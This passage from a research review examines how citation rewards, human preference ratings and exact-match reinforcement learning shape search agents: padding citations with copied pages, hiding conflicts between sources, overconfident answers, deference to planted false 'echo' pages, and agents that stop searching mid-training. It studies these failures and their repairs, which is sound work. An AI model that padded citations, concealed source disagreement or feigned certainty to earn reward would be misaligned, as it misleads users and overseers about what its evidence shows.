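A chain of pages can still earn the full reward without corroborating any of its facts. In the lighthouse example, three pages can be enough, although each fact rests on only one of them. If the page for the opening year is one of the copied websites, the agent answers 1931 and earns 0, but only because the trainers have the right answer on file. If the websites had copied the right year, the chain would have earned the full reward.

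Chains can catch some mistakes, though. Suppose the question asks which bridge has five arches, opened in 1933 and was designed by a lighthouse builder. If three pages each confirm one of these details for the same bridge, the agent is unlikely to have found the wrong one, even though each detail has only one source.

### Padding and independence

Scores based on support address a basic failure, in which the cited pages don't back up the claim. Gao and colleagues found that, on one set of how and why questions, even the best models' answers lacked complete citation support about half the time. A reader who can't trust that a cited page contains the claim gains little from seeing three such pages.

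Rewarding each extra citation would also encourage padding. An agent that listed all eight copied websites would score higher than one that cited the county record and the reporter's account. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by reading at most 20 cited pages per answer. Gao and colleagues value precision partly because it spares readers from checking unnecessary passages. These are good reasons not to reward the number of sources, but a reward could instead depend on how many separate origins the sources have.

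Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, designed a reward that tests whether sources have independent origins. None of the earlier benchmarks and rewards in their comparison did this. Yang and colleagues' bonus for tracing a claim to its primary source comes close, but it does not require a second, separate origin.

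Zhao and colleagues first examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several web addresses that led back to a single source. In another 12.5%, it retrieved conflicting evidence without acknowledging the conflict. An outcome reward would have missed both faults, since every answer had passed. The data are mainly Chinese and come from one service, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

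Their reward model asks a series of questions and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources have at least two independent roots?
4. If sources conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer combine agreeing evidence fairly, or say which sources disagree?
6. If there is a conflict, does it weigh the sources sensibly?

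The label is the number of the failed question, or 7 if the answer passes every question that applies. The reward is the label minus 1, divided by 6. The table compares this reward with the others for the simple question of when the bridge opened.

| Score | County record alone (1933) | Three independent sources (1933) | Three copied websites (1931) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, recall and precision | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
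| Shao and colleagues, citation reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choi and colleagues, if the author cited the record | 1 | Only one source allowed | Only one source allowed |
| Zhang and colleagues, total reward | 1 | 1 | 0, because the year is wrong |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.17 | Up to 1 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the answer with three independent sources earns 1 only if it also deals properly with any conflict. If the copied websites were among the search results and the answer didn't mention their date, it would fail the fourth question and earn 0.5. The reward is unusual because it gives an agent credit for disclosing disagreement.

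The reward also gives three copies of an error twice the score of the primary source alone, because the copies pass the question about the number of sources. Suppose half the trajectories in a GRPO group cite the county record and half cite three copied websites. After normalization, the trajectories citing the copies have an advantage of +1 and those citing the record have −1, so the reward encourages padding at the low end of its scale. The reward doesn't measure whether the answer is true. Zhao and colleagues say it should be used with a check that does, which would remove the incentive in this example. The incentive would remain if the copies had the right year.

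Zhao and colleagues used the reward to train a model that wrote answers from fixed sets of retrieved documents. The average label from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of the improvement came from citing sources at all, as answers without a valid citation fell from 186 to 20 out of 512. Answers citing several sources that all traced back to one root rose from 123 to 172. Among answers that reached the independence question, the share that passed rose from about 57% to 65%, a much smaller change than the average label suggests.

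Some of the remaining failures are due to the documents. If all the supporting pages come from the same original source, no truthful answer can get beyond label 3, even if it warns the user that the pages are copies. A search agent could look for another source, but this model couldn't search again. The experiment therefore can't show whether rewarding independent sources would make an agent keep searching until it found the county record.

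## Studies of human raters and reward models

When developers use exact match or a citation score, they decide in advance what earns a reward, but in preference training the reward comes from people's choices between answers. If people tend to choose answers that sound decisive, an assistant could learn to turn conflicting evidence into one confident answer, even though no developer wanted that.

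Human ratings could make an assistant prematurely confident only if raters favour decisive answers, the reward model learns that preference from their choices, and training passes it on to the assistant. There is good evidence about reward models, less about raters, and very little about whether the assistant ends up hiding disagreement between its sources.

### From choices to rewards

A reward model gives a score $R(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

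$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(R(x,a) - R(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices by minimizing a loss, which Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, write as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. The formula contains no term for whether either answer is true.

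Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the bridge question. One says that the bridge opened in 1931. The other says that many websites give 1931 but the county record gives 1933. The raters don't check, and 60 of them choose the decisive answer. If $d$ is the decisive answer's score minus the other's, the average loss is

$$-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which gives $d = \log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the decisive answer gives 1933 instead, raters who can't tell which year is right will probably split 60 to 40 again, and the best value of $d$ is again 0.41. Over many such questions, the winning answers have little in common except that they are decisive, so the reward model learns a bonus of 0.41 for decisiveness, whichever answer is right.

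Training can then turn a modest majority into a near-universal habit. In direct preference optimization, the assistant's own probabilities play the part of the reward model's score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability of the answer before training, π is the probability after it, and β controls how far training may move the model. A score difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the decisive answer by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, or about 58 when β is 0.1. At the optimum for that β, an assistant that gave each of the two answers half the time before training would report the conflict in fewer than 2% of cases, although 40% of raters wanted it to. With β at 1, it would still report the conflict 40% of the time. Real training runs often stop short of the optimum, but they still shift the assistant toward the decisive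 answer.

### What raters reward

The suspicion that people favour confident text predates most search agents. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters were more likely to overlook factual errors in assertive answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined datasets used for preference training and found that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

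People also act on hedges when they see them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted what an AI partner told them. When the experimenters added hedges to exactly the turns on which the AI was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the correct, unhedged turns did not change significantly (79% against 74%). In another condition, the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, which flagged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of both kinds of turn fell, but not significantly.

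The hedges helped people reject errors, as they should, but their effect on trust is awkward for preference training. A rater who trusts an answer less because it hedges may also rate it lower, and the reward model is trained only on the ratings. However, the experiment measured whether people accepted an answer, not which of two answers they preferred, and someone who rejects a hedged answer may still appreciate the warning.

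*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) provides the largest relevant collection of votes on assistants that search the web. Between March and May 2025, visitors to a public website asked their own questions, read answers from two anonymous search assistants side by side, and voted for the one they preferred. The site collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. Miroyan and colleagues then added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model to see which were associated with winning.

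Longer answers won more often (coefficient 0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209). By the formula above, a coefficient of 0.209 means that one unit of difference on a normalized scale raises an even chance of winning to about 55%. For a sample of roughly 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so voters tended to favor answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly as those with more supporting ones. Preference training on such votes could therefore reward padding that the citation formulas are meant to detect.

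Voters did not seem to favour shallow research as such. The model sonar-pro won 63.9% of its comparisons with a large allowance of search results and 57.6% with a medium one, though versions of GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Voters may reward the appearance of thorough research more than its substance. An answer that cited all eight copied bridge websites would look well researched to a voter who didn't open them.

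These findings make the prediction for conflicting evidence less clear than the example with 60 raters suggests. An answer that reports both dates is usually longer and cites more pages than one that reports a single date, which might make up for the approval it loses by sounding unsure. None of these coefficients isolates the effect of reporting a conflict. They are also correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, so raters may prefer longer answers because those answers tend to be better.

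### Reward models and stated confidence

Reward models are easier to study than people, because an experimenter can change one phrase in an answer and measure how the reward score changes. Leng and colleagues used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction before each prompt to give a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached random confidence scores to the responses, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

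Leng and colleagues gave reward models two copies of the same response that differed only in the attached confidence score. Every model they tested favoured the high-confidence copy, even when the response was the worse one in its original pair, though the strength of the bias varied. When the better response carried a low score and the worse response a high one, the reward model picked the worse response substantially more often. The bias was weaker but still present when they removed the instruction and left only the scores.

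Since the copies were otherwise identical, the stated confidence must have caused the difference. The design is less informative about ordinary answers, which rarely end with a confidence score, and a low score differs from a report that two sources disagree.

Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. On several sets of questions, the trained models mostly gave confidence scores near the top of the scale, while the earlier versions' scores were more spread out. To measure the effect on calibration, they trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, two fairly small open models, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method related to GRPO. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on six datasets with two styles of prompt.

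The paper concludes that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but its results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in nine of the twelve comparisons. For Mistral-7B, when it answered without reasoning first, the error rose on five of the six datasets, mostly by small amounts.

The improvements in calibration are less reassuring than they look, because they probably came from answering more questions correctly rather than from learning when to be less confident. On a set of school mathematics problems that Llama3-8B solved step by step, training raised accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and reduced the calibration error from 0.437 to 0.257. A model that always expressed complete certainty would have an error equal to its share of wrong answers, which here would be 0.452 before training and 0.261 after. The trained model was probably close to expressing complete certainty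 every time.

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. One continues training the reward model on responses with high and low confidence scores, $h$ and $l$, using the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big) + \log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)\right]$$

The reward model then learns to give confidence a bonus on chosen responses and a penalty on rejected ones. The alternative leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score:

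$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score of the response without its confidence statement, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. Stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward if the response scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

On a set of commonsense questions that Llama3-8B answered directly, the calibration error was 0.173 after ordinary training, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 77% throughout, so reducing the bias doesn't seem to make the model less capable. But both methods measure quality by the preference data or a score learned from them. If raters chose the answer 1931, the retrained reward model would learn to reward stating 1931 with confidence.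 Leng and colleagues also kept only pairs of answers that clearly differed in quality, where the data allowed it, and answers to a question on which sources conflict often don't differ clearly.

Newer reward models show the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a later version of the same benchmark. The study expressed uncertainty in words rather than numbers, by putting a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. All five models significantly favoured a wrong answer without the hedge over the same answer with it. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

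Fein and colleagues could remove much of the bias with a simple operation. They averaged the difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. This gives a direction $p$, which they then removed from each activation vector $h$:

$$h_{\mathrm{null}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

After this, the reward models still scored direct answers higher on questions where they could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and scored hedged answers higher where they couldn't. The models apparently contained some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but a general preference for directness had masked it.

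Newer reward models also treat length differently from the voters in *Search Arena*. Fein and colleagues found that several recent models penalized long answers to mathematics problems, sometimes favouring a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. They attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for length. An assistant that adds a sentence explaining that its sources disagree might therefore do well with human voters and badly with the reward model used in their place.

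### When raters disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula reflects how many raters preferred an answer, but not why they split. In the bridge example, all 100 raters might be nearly indifferent, or 60 might always want a single date while 40 always want to know about a conflict. The bonus is 0.41 in both cases, but in the second the trained assistant would consistently serve 40% of its users badly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that standard reward models also fail to distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous choice. The formula would separate the two if training used every vote, since a unanimous choice would push the bonus far above 0.41, but a single label for each pair does not record the size of the majority.

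Raters often disagree when they judge research. In a check on 100 of the *Search Arena* votes, experts agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

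Lv and colleagues labeled each pair by majority vote of its raters, which is a common way to reduce noise but also enlarges a slight preference. If each of three independent raters has a 60% chance of choosing the decisive answer, the majority chooses it 64.8% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority labels would give decisiveness a bonus of 0.61 instead of 0.41.

### Rubrics learned from preferences

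Lv and colleagues didn't train an ordinary reward model on these labels. They used them to train a language model that writes a rubric for each research question. A judge scores a report on every item of the rubric, and the total is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $v_k$ is the score on item $k$ and $w_k$ is the item's weight. During training, a rubric earned +1 if it ranked the experts' preferred report above the other one and −1 if it didn't. Another language model also scored the quality of the rubric itself. The resulting rubrics agreed with the experts on 65.7% of new pairs, compared with 60.8% for rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without this training and 48.8% for a general rubric written by people.

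A rubric can give credit for reporting that sources disagree, which a single preference score can't do explicitly. It is hard to tell whether these rubrics do so. Lv and colleagues print one in full, for a report on common network failures. Its 13 items include causes, troubleshooting steps, clear structure and a professional tone, but none concerns conflicting sources. This example is weak evidence either way, because conflicting sources are unlikely to matter much in a report on that topic, and the system wrote about 75,000 items in total.

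The experts' instructions were fairly sensible on this point. Important counter-evidence and alternative views counted towards a report's completeness, and "hedging without substance" counted against its usefulness. Usefulness took priority when the two conflicted. An expert following the rules could therefore reward a report for giving both dates with their sources, or mark it down for not committing to one.

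The instructions to the agent that wrote the reports were much less even-handed. They told it not to add uncertainty disclaimers and not to let the report contain contradictory statements. If new information conflicted with the draft, the agent was to decide whether to replace the old version. Suppose it had written 1931 and then read the county record. It could change the year or keep it, but nothing told it to mention both. (Stating that two sources disagree is not itself a contradiction, though a language model could easily treat it as one.)

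The same workflow produced the pairs of reports that the experts compared. If it applied these instructions there too, the experts would seldom have seen a report that disclosed a conflict next to one that concealed it. Their choices could then reveal little about whether they value disclosure, and a rubric learned from those choices would be unlikely to mention it. The rubric would partly reflect the developers' decision about how reports should read, but it would look like a human preference for tidy reports.

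### The untested step

Training on the learned rubrics improved the reports by the measures Lv and colleagues used. One agent's overall score on a public benchmark rose from 41.8 to 49.3. The benchmark covers comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability, and a report could improve on all four while disclosing fewer conflicts between its sources. Leng and colleagues also trained models on preferences, but they measured stated confidence on questions with known answers and gave the models no conflicting sources to report.

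*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a model directly towards confident language. Part of its reward counts how many words and phrases from a fixed list, such as "certainly" and "no doubt", appear in the response:

$$r_{\mathrm{conf}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of listed terms used}}{\text{number of terms on the list}},\ 0.5\right)$$

The formula is meant to imitate raters who favour confident answers, so it assumes that raters have this preference, and represents it much more crudely than a reward model would. Such an experiment can show what happens to a model when it is rewarded for sounding sure, but not how strongly real raters' preferences reward this.

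In a direct test, experimenters would train one assistant on ordinary human preferences, give the versions from before and after training the same conflicting documents, and count how often each reported the conflict. They would also need a third version, trained on the same data with the preference for decisiveness removed, because preference training changes many other things at once. None of these three training studies made that comparison. Tests of how finished models handle conflicting documents can't replace it, because they don't show which stage of training produced the behaviour.

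Preference training would explain some signs of shallow research better than others. Raters see an assistant's answers but usually not the searches it failed to run. Rewarding decisiveness could teach an assistant to leave out a disagreement it has found or to sound surer than it should, but it gives no direct reason to stop searching. The *Search Arena* votes, if anything, favour assistants that retrieve more.

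Raters may have good reason to prefer direct answers, because many conflicts between sources are trivial, such as a misprint, an outdated page, or a figure that one site has rounded. A user who asks when a bridge opened may be right to prefer "1933" to a paragraph about websites that disagree. Fein and colleagues allow for this in their standard for an unbiased reward model. The model should rank a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer at least as high as a direct wrong one, so a preference for directness is a fault only when the answer is wrong.

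The reply shows that a 60–40 split doesn't prove the raters are biased. Suppose that 80% of the comparisons involve trivial conflicts, on which 70% of raters choose the decisive answer, and the other 20% involve serious ones, on which only 20% do. The decisive answer then wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% of the time, although the raters have behaved reasonably. A reward model that distinguished the two kinds of conflict would give decisiveness a bonus of about 0.85 on trivial conflicts and a penalty of about 1.39 on serious ones. Without that distinction, it would give decisiveness a bonus of 0.41 everywhere, including on a question about drug doses where two good sources contradict each other.

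## Training experiments on search agents

Researchers study how training affects searching by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning, or by measuring it at intervals during training. Their results conflict. In some experiments the trained agent searched more than the model it started from and answered less hastily, but in one the agent stopped searching altogether.

### The Search-R1 recipe

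Most of these experiments use or adapt *Search-R1*, the 2025 recipe by Jin and colleagues. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it to vary its parts one at a time. The training questions come from two public collections, Natural Questions, where a single passage usually contains the answer, and HotpotQA, where the agent has to link facts from different passages. The search engine covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returns three passages per query. The models are open ones from the Qwen2.5 family with 3 or 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind commercial assistants.

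The agent is rewarded for exact-match answers and is not penalized for searching. It searches a clean copy of Wikipedia, which contains few planted or copied errors that would teach it to distrust the first passage it finds.

### What exact-match training does to guessing

Yang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of agents before and after this kind of training. They collected 1,114 test questions that each require several linked facts, and for each they identified the Wikipedia passage that states the answer, which stands in for the primary source. In one version of the test, they deleted that passage, then repeatedly queried the search engine and removed related passages until the answer no longer came up. The prompt allowed the agent to abstain, which was now the right response.

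Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After at most 100 steps of exact-match training, it abstained on 3% to 14%, depending on the run. The λ threshold predicts this drop for exact match, where λ is 0.

The 47% overstates how much ability to detect missing evidence the model lost, though. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the passage was missing than when it was present, so the untrained model must have been refusing many questions that it could have looked up. Training turned a model that refused too readily into one that hardly ever refused, and neither was very good at detecting when the evidence was missing.

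The prompt used in training also seems to matter. The published Search-R1 agent was trained with a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining. When Yang and colleagues gave it a prompt that allows abstaining, it abstained on 36.6% of the questions with deleted evidence and 30.2% of those with the evidence in place. When they trained a model with exact match under the prompt that allows abstaining, its abstention rate fell to 1.4%. Exact match probably reduces abstention most when the model can try abstaining during training and is never rewarded for it.

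### What it does to echoes

In the other main version of the test, Yang and colleagues kept the passage in the collection and added echoes. To make the echoes, a language model wrote a short, unsupported claim that gave a plausible wrong answer, then paraphrased it up to eight times. One question asks in what year the man for whom William Flannery worked as an architect entered the publishing business. Wikipedia's article on Flannery names the man as William Randolph Hearst, and the article on Hearst gives the year as 1887. Eight planted pages give 1890. The Search-R1 agent ran one search, found the planted pages and answered 1890.

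Yang and colleagues measure deference as the share of questions answered correctly on the clean collection for which the model switches to the planted answer once the echoes are added. With eight echoes, deference was 61% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for the Search-R1 agent built on it. They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies deference.

This is weaker evidence than the loss of abstention. The untrained model answered only about 200 of the 1,114 questions correctly on the clean collection, and Search-R1 about 300. At those sample sizes, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. In the paper's main results, the gap is about ten points (58.8% against 69.1%), which is harder to dismiss. Exact-match training also raised deference from 62.5% to 71.5% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but lowered it from 70.0% to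 66.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another company. With one echo instead of eight, it lowered deference in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 41.9% to 35.2%. The results are stronger evidence that exact-match training does not eliminate deference than that it causes it.

One result from the same experiments counts against the idea that outcome rewards make research shallow. On the clean collection, with a search engine the agents had not used in training, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.22 searches per question and the version trained with an exact-match reward averaged 2.51. With eight echoes present, the averages were 1.10 and 2.01. The trained model also reached the passage with the true answer more than twice as often (15.9% of the time against 7.1%), but it still adopted the planted answer in most of the cases it would otherwise have got right.

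The published Search-R1 agent searched less when echoes were present, whether they were true or false. It averaged 2.49 searches on the clean collection, 1.89 when eight echoes stated a false answer, and 1.91 when eight stated the true one. In a repeat of the test, raising the limit from four searches to eight increased the average under false echoes only from 1.94 to 2.02, so the limit wasn't the reason for the drop.

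Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to how agents find evidence rather than how they weigh it. The exact-match agent deferred to eight echoes 33.7% of the time when it had retrieved the right passage and 81.9% of the time when it hadn't. But the questions on which an agent finds the passage may also be easier. Another experiment in the paper further complicates this explanation. Software blocked the Search-R1 agent from answering before its third search. The agent then found the passage in 29.5% of cases, about twice as often as before, but its deference rate fell only to 55.5%.

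In some of the extra queries, the agent searched for the wrong thing. On a question about who wrote a song, the planted pages named Tim Hanseroth. Without being forced to make a second query, the agent searched for his name, found a page confirming that he wrote songs for the performer, and gave him as the answer. The true author was Phil Hanseroth. An extra search of this kind uses as many resources as a useful one but provides only false reassurance.

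### Repairing the agent

EchoSpec, the fix Yang and colleagues propose, changes both the agent's training material and its reward. Training questions come with altered versions of the collection, and each alteration has a known right response. Adding paraphrases of the true passage, or echoes of a true or false claim, doesn't change the right answer. Editing the passage itself changes the answer, and deleting it means the agent should abstain. The true and false echoes have the same wording apart from the answer, so the agent can't learn to spot false ones by their style or to reject whatever appears many times, and has to look for the passage instead.

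Because untrained agents seldom did this, Yang and colleagues began with demonstrations. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model a note naming the chain of articles that led to the answer, then let it search. They kept a run only if the model retrieved the passage and answered correctly or, when the passage was missing, searched at least three times and then abstained. They rejected runs that mentioned the note or looked up an article before any retrieved text had pointed to it. They trained the smaller model on 3,582 of the remaining runs, with the note removed. They then gave it 200 steps of reinforcement learning, using the reward that favours retrieved evidence and penalizes wrong answers.

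The repaired Qwen2.5-7B deferred to eight echoes in 28.9% of cases, compared with 58.6% to 72.9% for seven published agents trained with reinforcement learning. It reached the true passage 25.8% of the time and answered 16.7% of the questions correctly, three times the share of the untrained model. On the clean collection, it searched only slightly more than Search-R1 (2.71 searches against 2.52). When the echoes were added, Search-R1 fell to 1.94 searches, while the repaired agent rose slightly to 2.81.

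In the Flannery example, the repaired agent first searched for the architect and learned who had employed him. It then searched for Hearst and found 1887.

Some of the improvement may consist of refusals, because an abstention doesn't count as deference. The agent also deferred only 19.0% of the time to echoes written by the model family that wrote its training echoes, compared with 38.8% for echoes from an unfamiliar family. Training only partly repaired abstention. The Qwen agent abstained on 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence and 27.8% of those with the evidence intact, a separation barely better than the untrained model's. The Llama version separated them far better, at 52.5% and 25.0%.

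Yang and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, which helps to show what had been wrong with ordinary training:

| Version of the Qwen2.5-7B agent | Deference to eight echoes | Abstention when evidence is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Demonstrations only, no reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 33.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only, no demonstrations | 69.4% | 32.5% |
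| No penalty for wrong answers | 29.3% | 20.6% |
| No bonus for reaching the passage | 29.1% | 40.7% |
| Full reward for right answers without the passage | 31.1% | 39.6% |
| Demonstrations from the 7B model itself | 51.5% | 36.9% |

Reinforcement learning with the new reward but without demonstrations left the agent as deferential as Search-R1. When reinforcement learning followed the demonstrations, it cut deference by 18 points. The same kind of training can apparently strengthen a shallow habit or help remove it, depending on what the agent does when training begins.

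Removing individual terms from the reward had less effect than one might expect. Dropping the penalty for wrong answers reduced abstention, as expected from the reward arithmetic, but hardly changed deference. Dropping either of the two terms that favour retrieved evidence changed little, though these comparisons rest on single training runs, and the remaining term could have made up for the missing one.

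Most of the improvement came from the larger model's demonstrations, which suggests that the small agent lacked a skill as well as an incentive. However, without a note to guide it, the larger model deferred to eight copies 63% of the time. It could follow a chain of articles when someone named them, but it usually didn't get past the copies on its own. Because the note revealed where to look, this doesn't show whether the model was unable to find the path or just tended not to search for it.

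A developer who compared agents by exact match, the usual score, would prefer Search-R1 to the repaired agent. Across seven standard question sets, Search-R1 gave a matching answer 38.4% of the time and the repaired agent 34.9%. But the repaired agent declined some questions, and 47.1% of the answers it did give were right, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1, which never declined. Exact match counts these refusals against the repaired agent, even though they make it more reliable.

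It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial assistants. Yang and colleagues trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested the 32-billion-parameter model without training it. The agents had four searches by default and never more than eight, whereas Moonshot AI's commercial agent averages 23 reasoning steps per task. Each query returned three passages, so eight echoes can fill nearly three full pages of results, which is harsher than what a search on the web returns for most questions. However, people deliberately manipulate search rankings on the web, and these tests, which used Wikipedia, had no equivalent.

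### Agents that wait for better evidence

SeekBench, the study behind the overconfidence rates of 63.1% and 35.3%, seems to show the opposite. Shao and colleagues compared an untrained Qwen2.5-7B with four published agents that other groups had built from it by reinforcement learning. They collected 28,493 trajectories on the seven standard question sets. A language model labelled the evidence at each turn, and on a sample of 190 trajectories its labels matched experts' labels nearly as well as the experts' labels matched one another.

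| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence | Gave no answer despite good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Untrained model with worked examples in its prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

All four trained agents, in the lower rows, answered prematurely less often than the untrained model. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt achieved part of the same reduction without any training. Search-R1 looks the most careful, but in nearly a fifth of its trajectories it failed to answer after finding good evidence. Some of its apparent caution may come from runs that used up their turns, which lower the overconfidence rate without reflecting any judgement about evidence. Yang and colleagues print one such case, in which Search-R1 used all four searches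 on nearly identical queries about where a songwriter died and gave no answer.

Shao and colleagues also report an overall calibration error, which combines answering too early with failing to answer despite having good evidence. It fell only from 0.329 to 0.309, far less than the overconfidence rate did.

The paper contains another figure that appears to contradict the 35.3%. In an appendix on the timing of answers, Shao and colleagues write that trained agents answered overconfidently before reaching sufficient evidence in 76.5% of trajectories, a number *DoGBench* later cited. The two figures can't both be shares of all trajectories. They would be compatible if 76.5% were the share of premature answers among the trajectories that never reached good evidence. Those trajectories would then make up about 46% of the total (0.353 divided by 0.765). This reading is plausible but unconfirmed,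 because the paper doesn't state the denominator. Neither figure appears in the abstract of the version that Shao and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The 35.3% figure is safer to use because its definition is clearer.

Training improved the agents' timing but not their reasoning. Shao and colleagues measured the share of reasoning steps whose factual content the retrieved passages support. The untrained model, given worked examples, scored 0.27, higher than every trained agent. Search-R1 scored 0.08. The scoring rule exaggerates this weakness because it counts a step with a plan but no factual claim as ungrounded. An agent that writes "I should look up the architect's employer" loses marks even though the step is a good one.

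Shao and colleagues also tested searching and answering separately, by giving one agent the evidence another had collected and asking it for an answer. When Search-R1 answered from the untrained model's evidence, it scored 3.5 points higher than the untrained model did, on a measure that gives credit for partly matching answers. The full gap between the two agents was 5.8 points. More than half of Search-R1's gain thus seems to come from using evidence, and a smaller part from collecting it.

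SeekBench and EchoSpec conflict less than their headline claims suggest. Both show that, on ordinary questions with a clean collection, trained agents do more before they answer. They differ on what counts as enough evidence. The judge in SeekBench sees a query and its results, and rates the results sufficient if the answer seems to be present and clear if they concern one subject. Two copied websites plainly stating that a bridge opened in 1931 would pass. An agent that stopped there would count as well calibrated in SeekBench but deferential in EchoSpec. Reinforcement learning may well teach an agent to wait until a page states an answer without teaching it to check the page's source.

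### Faulty searches after outcome training

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied how 3B and 7B Qwen agents search after training with exact match as the only reward. They counted three faults: answering from memory without searching, repeating a query within a run, and issuing a malformed or empty query. The 3B agent had at least one of these faults in 23.4% of its runs.

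Runs with such faults did much worse. The 7B agent retrieved text containing the right answer in 37.4% of the faulty runs and 67.9% of the others, and its final answer matched the right one in 17.4% and 56.9%, respectively. Some of this gap must come from question difficulty, because an agent is more likely to repeat itself on hard questions. The faults also explain only part of the failure to find evidence, since about 80% of the 7B agent's runs that never retrieved the answer showed none of the three.

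Wang and colleagues then split the training into two stages. In the first, the agent received a reward of 1 if any retrieved passage contained the right answer, regardless of its final answer. In the second, it trained on exact match. The 3B agent's share of faulty runs fell from 23.4% to 7.0%, and the share in which it retrieved the answer rose from 59.5% to 64.5%. This is good evidence that training on exact match alone left room for better searching. It doesn't show that exact match created the faults, because both agents compared were trained, and the untrained model may have made more of them. The retrieval reward also has a gap, since any page containing the string "1933" would earn it, whether that page was the county record or a copy.

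### Runs that collapsed

In a few experiments, the agents' behaviour broke down during training. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a team in which one language model plays all the roles. A Leader splits the question into subtasks, Searchers gather evidence and write reports, and an Answerer replies using the reports the Leader passes on. In one variant, the Searchers' reward depended only on whether the team's final answer matched the reference answer.

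Sun and colleagues tested this variant every 100 steps on 1,000 questions:

| Training step | Runs with no search | Runs that gave a final answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 78.8% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 100% | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 100% | 99.5% | 19.2% |

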